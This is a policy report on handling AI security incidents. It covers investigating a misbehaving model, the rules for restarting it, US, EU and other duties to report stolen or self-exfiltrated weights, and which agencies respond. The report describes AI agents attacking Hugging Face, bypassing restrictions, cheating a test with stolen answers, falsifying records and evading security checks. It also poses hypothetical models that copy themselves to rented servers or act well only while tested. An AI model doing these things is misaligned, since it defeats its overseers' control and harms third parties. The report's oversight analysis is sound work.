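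Wijk and colleagues found no case in which Sol lied to them, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had. Adding more instances of Sol would not have solved this, because they would share the same weaknesses. A model from another developer would be a better second check, though it might have similar faults, given METR's 44 incidents. People can also hide known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the tool reports. AI is still worth using, since Wijk and colleagues could not have completed the work in six days by hand.

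### When may the model run again?

Developers need different conditions for restarting a suspect model than for reconnecting a repaired server. OpenAI approves each use of its withdrawn models separately and requires a restricted environment, monitoring and review. It did not let even its less risky hacking tests resume automatically. These rules are sensible, but they mostly limit what a model can do if it misbehaves. Before a restart, staff should also be able to explain why the model misbehaved and should have removed whatever earlier agents left behind.

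They then need to test the model under the conditions that caused the trouble, including impossible tasks and long working times. This takes a surprisingly large number of tests. If a model misbehaves in 0.3 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 1,000 independent runs is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent is therefore still barely plausible after a thousand clean runs. At that rate, about 60 of 20,000 agents would misbehave, and a single agent had started the main message board in July. O'Brien and colleagues add that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

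Better safeguards reduce the risk without removing it. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. The developer should therefore restart with a small number of agents and keep them separate, so that one failure cannot spread as it did in July.

Outside investigators are most useful at this point because the developer wants its model back. METR argues that independent researchers should lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious incidents. They should establish what the agents did and then trace the causes back to training. The Decoder lists the access METR considers necessary, and the investigators at OpenAI had only part of it.

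| Access METR asks for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | The origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

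The investigators' first visit gave them an incomplete picture, based on about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, and they substantially revised their findings. This is good evidence for outside investigation, because OpenAI's first selection had left out most of the relevant agents.

Bringing in outside investigators has drawbacks. METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Every visitor with deep access is another person who could leak something. Outsiders can also lend a company more credibility than their work justifies if readers overlook its limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without their marking it. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and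 that not wanting to discourage future invitations influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Publishing everything would remove the need to rely on chosen investigators. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants OpenAI to release complete traces of the models' activity. But those traces would also show other attackers which methods had worked. Giving several independent groups restricted access would provide much of the same scrutiny with less risk.

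The delay is a weak objection if the developer has already stopped the model, since containment does not have to wait for an inquiry. The developer's influence over the inquiry's scope is a more serious problem. Before a developer restarts a family of models, outsiders should at least be able to examine whether weights left its systems and whether the cause persists, and the developer should not be able to exclude either question.

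## Who must be told, and how soon

OpenAI invited its outside investigators and chose when to publish its own account. A duty to report takes some of these choices away from a company. It specifies which event triggers a report, when the report is due, who receives it and what it must contain. For stolen weights, the trigger is the main difficulty. Three US states have passed reporting laws for the leading AI developers, but none requires a developer to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

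### Three states, one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. All three laws require these developers to report any "critical safety incident", and they define the term in the same words. The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

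- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

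A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Theft of weights is therefore on the list only together with an injury. This limit was probably deliberate. In July 2025 the Californian bill still covered events such as "theft of sensitive technical details", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* recounts that the final version dropped a requirement to report code theft.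 New York's legislature first passed a text under which evidence of increased risk was enough, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists the compromise or release of weights among the causes named in that text. The state later replaced the text with California's definition.

The deadlines differ much more than the definitions. In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The governor had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down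 AI regs* (2025), so legislators won a concession on both points. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets 72 hours from reasonable belief, and the developer must tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

When a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, all three laws shorten the limit to 24 hours, and the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police. If thieves have taken a model that could help them build a weapon next week, but nobody has been hurt yet, the theft does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the 24-hour limit does not apply.

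The reports are short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a brief description. The states' reporting forms also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* (2026), but the bill's reporting section gives no start date. Illinois laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass, which would be 2027. The summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read to mean that the reporting duty starts in 2028, along with the duty to publish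 a safety framework. A developer that is ready to report by 1 January 2027 will be on time under either reading.

In New York or Illinois, a developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For the developers covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

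### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Like the American definitions, the Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, including death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. On this wording alone, it is arguable whether a theft that hurt nobody would count.

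The code of practice that accompanies the Act is clearer. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The code counts exfiltration and self-exfiltration of weights as serious breaches even if no one is hurt. Suspicion can be enough to require a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model "reasonably suspected" of having caused a disruption.

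A signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it is subject only to the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay".

It is less certain whether these rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. The reporting duty begins once a provider has placed a model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of that attack. In the version of the code published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, however, signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout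 a model's life, including development before release. They also agree to protect unreleased weights, and ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* mentions sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. A company could therefore have to protect an unreleased model's weights and still argue that it need not report their loss. That argument would be weaker for the attack on Hugging Face as a whole, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

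The EU rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Investors, infrastructure, customers and insurers

Several older duties that are not specific to AI may be more likely to apply to a theft of weights. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to publicly disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company may not unreasonably delay making that decision. The filing describes the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the incident. It can omit technical details that would hamper the response, and the US attorney general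 can postpone it if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

The theft of a model would probably be material for a company whose main asset is that model, but less obviously so for a conglomerate. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenues of about $350 billion in 2024, and the nearly $200 million that RAND cited as the training cost of Gemini Ultra is less than 0.1 per cent of that. The company's lawyers would also have to consider its reputation and the possible misuse of the model, but they could still conclude that no filing was due. A privately owned developer does not have this duty to file.

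The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could fill part of this gap. It will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred. They will have to report ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties depend on a final rule, which was due by October 2025. In July 2026 CISA expected to finish it in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though anyone else may.

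CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered most companies above a certain size in sixteen sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have applied to large AI developers. Covered companies would have had to report a serious loss of confidentiality even if it caused no injury. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the final rule may well be narrower.

Duties to customers come mostly from contracts, which may require notice within a fixed number of hours. These duties matter especially to companies such as Fireworks that hold other people's weights. If the intruders also took personal data, breach-notification laws apply too. EU data protection law, for example, gives companies 72 hours to report most such breaches to the regulator. Weights are not usually personal data in the way that a billing record is, but a model can memorise parts of its training data, and European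 regulators assess case by case whether a model contains personal data.

Companies can easily forget to tell their insurer during an emergency, but cyber policies typically require notice as soon as practicable, and many require the insurer's consent before the company hires forensic specialists or lawyers. If the company gives notice late, it can lose its cover for those bills. Even if it gives prompt notice, it may have no cover for the lost value of the weights, because policies often exclude stolen trade secrets.

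### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content of the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident; theft of weights counts only with death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any internal use | In force |
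| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Enacted; reporting probably starts 1 January 2027 |
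| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a highly capable model on the EU market | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible remedies | In force and enforceable |
| EU code of practice | Serious breach, including exfiltration and self-exfiltration | 5 days; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response | Voluntary; applies to signatories |
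| SEC rule | Material cyber incident at a listed company | 4 business days from the decision that it is material | The public | Nature, scope, timing, likely impact | In effect since December 2023 |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Depends on the final rule | Not in force; awaiting approval on 10 November |
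| Contracts and insurance | As agreed | As agreed, often very short | Customers and insurers | As agreed | Varies |

### An attempt blocked at the network boundary

Suppose an outsider reaches a server holding weights and starts to copy them, but the company's egress controls stop the transfer before a usable part has left. Nobody is hurt, so none of the three state laws requires a report. Under the EU code, the exfiltration has not succeeded, though the break-in itself could be a serious breach. The incident is unlikely to be material to investors. CIRCIA will not cover the attempt itself, because the statute excludes events that only threaten to compromise a system. NIST's guide, by contrast, counts an imminent threat as an incident, so the company's staff would be handling an incident that the company did not have to report to any public authority.

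The result could be different if the model itself had attempted the theft. The state laws' deception category doesn't require success or injury, so a model that falsified its logs to hide a failed transfer might have triggered the duty to report, if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California can therefore require a report of a model's blocked attempt without requiring one for a successful theft by a foreign intelligence service.

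The company can still tell CISA voluntarily, and a warning about the intruder's methods may help other developers. According to Mascellino, a federal programme can protect such reports from public disclosure.

### A completed theft with no injury yet

If the outsider gets a complete copy but nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone, the three state laws still require no report. This case matters most for public safety because there is still some time to prepare for misuse. Even if the weights are worth more than the $1 billion threshold for property damage, the theft doesn't have to be reported, because the model must be doing something dangerous in the incident and here a person did the stealing.

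If the model was on the EU market, a signatory of the EU code would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office. A listed company would probably have to file with the SEC, and CIRCIA may eventually require a report to CISA. But today a privately owned American developer could lose the weights of an unreleased model without having to report it to any US authority, unless a government contract required it to.

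Two other provisions of the state laws limit what such a developer can do. California already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and New York and Illinois will too. If a company's framework promises to notify the government of any theft of weights, breaking that promise is a violation in itself. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer may be allowed to keep quiet about the theft, but publicly denying it would carry considerable legal risk.

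### A model on a rented server

In the last case, a model uses a stolen payment account to rent a server from another company and copies itself there. The copy is running outside the developer's control, and nobody has been hurt.

Neither the weights category nor the loss-of-control category applies without an injury, which leaves the deception category. If the model disguised the transfer as a backup, the developer has a strong reason to report. The definition of catastrophic risk includes evading the developer's control, so a copy that the developer cannot switch off is good evidence that the risk has increased. But if the model copied itself openly, past a monitor that nobody was watching, there may have been no deception and so no duty to report. The exception for tests would excuse a developer whose test was designed to provoke this kind of deception, but probably not one whose test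 of ordinary programming skill went wrong.

A lawyer might also argue that the incident fits the category for harm from a catastrophic risk, because the model has evaded control and the laws count intangible property. If the exposure of the weights amounted to more than $1 billion in property damage, the incident could qualify even if no one was injured. The argument is bold because the developer still has its own copy, and New York and Illinois expressly exclude a fall in a company's share value.

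Suppose every rule in the table applies and the developer has good evidence at noon on Friday 5 March 2027. Reports to New York and Illinois would be due by noon on Monday 8 March, as would a report to CISA if its rule were in force by then. The EU report would be due on Wednesday 10 March. If the developer judged the incident material on 5 March, its SEC filing would be due on Thursday 11 March. The California report would not be due until Saturday 20 March, when the copy would have been running for at least two weeks. If the developer found an imminent danger to life, the 24-hour limit would apply and the first report would be due on Saturday 6 March.

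The EU deadline applies only if the model is on the European market, so the AI Office might never hear about the theft of an internal research model.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the state laws' definition to the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote in July, when much less was public. Three of the definition's four categories require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred, so they consider the fourth, deception, which they divide into three conditions.

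Arnold and Llerena find it arguable that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but one could also say they simply used every available means. Nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The condition about tests was arguably met, since ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking ability in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is in their view the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They conclude that OpenAI was arguably not required to report.

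Evidence from August strengthens the case on deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some records, and The Next Web's account of their findings adds that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. Still, the falsifications were small tests, and the condition about catastrophic risk is as uncertain as before. Only California's law was in force in July, so OpenAI owed at most one short report, due within 15 days. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. The legal duty would have added very little here, but it could matter more if the next company is less forthcoming.

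Outsiders can't easily check whether developers obey these laws. California exempts the reports from its public-records act, and state lawmakers told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following state law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told the site that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

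### What Arnold and Llerena would change

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the laws require a report only after a developer knows whether a model deceived it and whether catastrophic risk has increased, even though finding out such things is the purpose of reporting. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has been harmed. More generally, they want the trigger to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an event. Good candidates would include unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and security failures.

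The reports would also have to contain more. After the attack on Hugging Face, people wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and how OpenAI meant to restart its tests. A report with only a date and a short description would not include any of this. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to refine the rules as they learn. New York has taken a step in this direction by letting its new office consider additional requirements, including for information after an incident. It is doubtful that the office could use that power to demand reports of harmless thefts, because the statute itself defines which incidents count.

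Arnold and Llerena also want more visibility into models that companies use only internally, which are often more capable than any on the market and may run with fewer safeguards. Regular reports could provide much of this. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. But a duty to report only the risks a company has assessed gives it a reason to assess less, so Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments.

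The proposal on theft is the easiest to adopt and probably the most useful. Legislators could mostly achieve it by deleting the words about death and injury from the weights category. Investigators can often establish exfiltration from logs, unlike "deception" or "loss of control". The deletion would also make some harmless cases reportable, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, so legislators might want to keep a seriousness requirement for access alone and drop it for exfiltration.

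### Is early reporting worth it?

All three state laws let a developer amend its report, so it can report before it is certain. They also exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on misleading ones, so an honest early mistake should not be punished. The usual objection to short deadlines is that early reports can be wrong. Fireworks at first reported no access to customers' models and later had to correct this, so a regulator who relied on the first notice would have been misled on the most important point. But Hugging Face learned the extent of its breach in stages over six weeks, and waiting for certainty would have meant saying nothing during that time.

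A low threshold could also produce too many reports. When CISA proposed its rule, commenters feared that the broad definition would flood the agency with minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In the earlier example of a monitor with one false alarm a day, reporting every flag would produce 1,000 false reports over 1,000 days and at most one real one. Reporting only when a second, independent monitor agreed would produce about two reports. "Reasonable belief" is a sensible but vague limit. A confirmed theft clearly meets it, and a single flag with a 0.09 per cent chance of being real clearly does not. Lawyers could disagree about a flag from two agreeing monitors, which has a 45 per cent chance of being real.

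Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a report may describe a weakness they have not yet fixed and the agency that receives it can be hacked. The state laws partly address this by exempting reports from public-records requests and requiring only a plain description, which need not explain how the thief got in. California and Illinois require officials to weigh trade secrets and security heavily before they pass a report on, while New York only permits them to. Disclosures under the SEC rule are public, so the thief can read them. Art Coviello said RSA stayed silent in 2011 because details would help the attackers, a reason that applies more to a public filing than to a confidential notice to an agency.

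Reporting can also distract the people who are trying to stop the theft. A five-sentence report to a state office should not take a lawyer long, but a company may owe different reports to half a dozen recipients within the same week. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that officials had given a lot of attention to fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements. That may not help AI developers much. The states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but the rule has to address catastrophic risk from AI, and Illinois also insists on independent audits, which CIRCIA was not designed to require. Developers would do better to write the templates and list the contacts in advance. Preparation also matters because, according to the EU code, relevant information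 may already be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices a serious incident.

The fear of liability is harder to dismiss. A report records when the company knew of the incident, and a prosecutor or customer may later use it against the company. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue for violations of their acts. But none of these laws stops someone from suing over the theft itself. In Illinois, the attorney general receives the reports and is also the only official who can sue a developer for the penalty for failing to report, which will make some companies word their reports very carefully. CIRCIA offers more protection, because Congress barred the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits. Another federal law protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, but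 it is unlikely to persuade a cautious lawyer because it keeps expiring. *On the Sixth Day of Data*, published by JD Supra, reports that the law lapsed in October 2025 and that Congress revived it only until the end of January 2026. In November 2026 business groups were asking Congress to renew it for ten years, according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

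Reporting in two stages would weaken most of these objections. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the incident is over. For a suspected theft of weights, the notice could give the model's name, the time of the alarm, the strength of the evidence, whether data might still be leaving, and a telephone number. The company would know this within hours and could report it without guessing at the cause or admitting fault. Under some proposals, the government would receive such a notice within 24 hours.

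The second stage has to be compulsory, or a company can file a five-line notice and do nothing more. The EU code requires updates and a final report, but the follow-up is optional in the three states. Arnold and Llerena would also allow more time for many incidents, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face. That makes sense for the full report, but not for the first notice of a theft that may still be under way. In the earlier example of a 200-day theft, a notice within 72 hours could reach the authorities when less than 2 per cent of the weights had been stolen. If compression cut the theft to 12.5 days, it would be over before California's 15-day deadline.

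## Which public body should act

Reporting stolen weights achieves little unless the office that receives the report can act on it. A government can help the victim, investigate the crime, supply intelligence, or order the developer to take measures, and these tasks require different skills and legal powers. In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive divides help, investigation and intelligence among three agencies, but it gives none of them new powers over private companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced a developer to act, apparently using a law written for exports.

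### Help, investigation and intelligence

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), applies to any event on a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers or the information on them. It therefore covers attempts to copy weights, even failed ones, whether by a person or a model.

The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads "asset response", which includes helping the victim protect its systems and looking for other organisations with the same weakness. The FBI leads "threat response", which includes collecting evidence, identifying the attackers, and finding ways to disrupt them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means combining what the intelligence agencies know about a threat and working out what they are missing.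 Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compares an incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the police.

In the earlier example, alarms from two independent monitors meant a 45 per cent chance of a real theft. A developer in that position can call either CISA or the FBI, because whichever agency hears of an incident first must quickly tell the others. CISA could help the developer find and close the route by which data was leaving. FBI agents would want to collect evidence from the affected machines before anyone rebuilt them, while the developer would want to restore its service. PPD-41 directs agencies to balance these interests but doesn't rank them.

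The developer also keeps considerable control over who learns of the theft. Under PPD-41, federal responders generally defer to the victim on notifying other companies and the public. A developer that didn't want its rivals to know could probably delay a warning to them, even though the same thief might target them next.

The directive has extra arrangements for "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. The theft of a leading model would probably qualify, but a single flag from a monitor would not. In a significant incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group, and the victim can take part. The group does not change any agency's legal powers.

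PPD-41 is ten years old but still seems to be in force. PYMNTS, citing Nextgov/FCW, reported that the Trump administration planned to review and possibly revise the directive alongside a new cyber strategy. In its September 2026 strategy, the FBI still cites the directive as the basis for its leading role.

The agencies have changed more than the directive. In December 2024 CISA published a draft update of the national plan that puts PPD-41 into practice, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024). By March 2026 CISA had lost at least a third of its staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026), and its acting director had just moved to another post. CISA still has the formal duty to help a developer, but fewer people to send.

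### Where the NSA and CAISI fit

Two bodies with relevant expertise have no lead role under PPD-41. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 expanded its work with AI companies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says one aim is to protect leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The NSA's AI Security Center is among the bodies that must work with industry on this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists information sharing, joint testing and technical support as possible forms of help. Axios reported that the memorandum also set an October deadline for a programme in which companies and security agencies would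 share threat intelligence.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It leads a taskforce with experts from several departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* explains. If someone stole a model that CAISI had tested, its staff could estimate what a thief might do with it. That would help to estimate *L*, the loss if the theft succeeds, which is hard for a responder to judge alone at short notice. But CAISI is not an emergency service, and it can't order a developer to stop anything.

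In October 2026 the White House created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which takes it into early 2027. The announcement came days after a new executive order and an agreement with industry. When the White House presented these, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

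CISA has had no part in the public discussions of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. For now, a developer whose weights are being copied should still call CISA or the FBI, and should have the names and numbers ready.

### The same tasks in the UK and the EU

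| Task | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the victim | CISA | National Cyber Security Centre | National incident response teams |
| Investigate the crime | FBI | National Crime Agency and police | National police forces, with support from Europol |
| Supply intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with the NSA and others | GCHQ and MI5 | National intelligence services |
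| Order measures | No dedicated power; the Commerce Department has used export controls | No dedicated power over AI developers | European Commission, through its AI Office |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The people who help a victim therefore work in the same organisation as some of those who watch foreign hackers, which could save time. The separate AI Security Institute tests models, much as CAISI does, but has no statutory power to give orders to their developers.

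The EU has the clearest power to order measures. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But taking a model off the European market doesn't disconnect a thief from the server holding its weights. Practical help has to come from member states, which may divide the work between agencies. Germany's planned AI institute would combine security, under the country's cybersecurity office, with safety, under its network regulator. LawAI describes the institute's scope as unsettled.

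### The order to Anthropic of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The relevant section states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. One aim of the order is to protect against theft by adversaries, but it contains no procedure for handling a suspected theft.

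Ten days later, at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing mandatory restrictions. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as an order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "by any foreign national". The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the withdrawal to a day later.

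The stated reason was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not stolen weights. In the government's version, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model when the administration asked. Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic denied that this justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

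On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a restricted group. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on its export regulations, under a law passed in 2018. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the law allows such letters for activities that may involve developing weapons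 of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

It is doubtful whether export law reaches this far. Anthropic's customers send questions to servers and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes access to a capability as crossing the border, but not the technology itself. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes the order as extending transfer rules to mere use. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

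Export law fits model weights better than it fits the use of a model, because weights are the technology itself. The order to Anthropic therefore has a weak legal basis where it controls use. The Biden administration briefly put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but its successor announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Commerce does not enforce the entry.

### What such an order could do about a theft

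The June episode shows that an American official can force a developer to withdraw a model within hours. Withdrawal might help against a thief who was smuggling weights out through the model's replies, because it would end the replies, but it would not stop a thief who was copying a backup or using an employee's login.

An export licence is also poorly suited to containing a theft, because it restricts what the owner may transfer and a thief won't apply for one. The government might want the developer to isolate a server, replace its keys or keep a training run paused, and it is far from clear that a licence requirement would let it order any of these steps. A ban on access by foreign nationals could even hinder containment by excluding some of the developer's security staff. Rozenshtein makes the same point about the researchers Anthropic would have needed to fix its jailbreak.

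Formal orders may rarely be needed. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls made such requests voluntary in name only. If an official asked a developer to take a model offline during a suspected theft, the developer would probably comply.

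But a company can't know in advance when that call will come. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework was still unpublished in October, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes how quickly the administration moved from barring compulsory licences to imposing export controls. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as the regime the president had disclaimed, applied with even less process than the voluntary framework.

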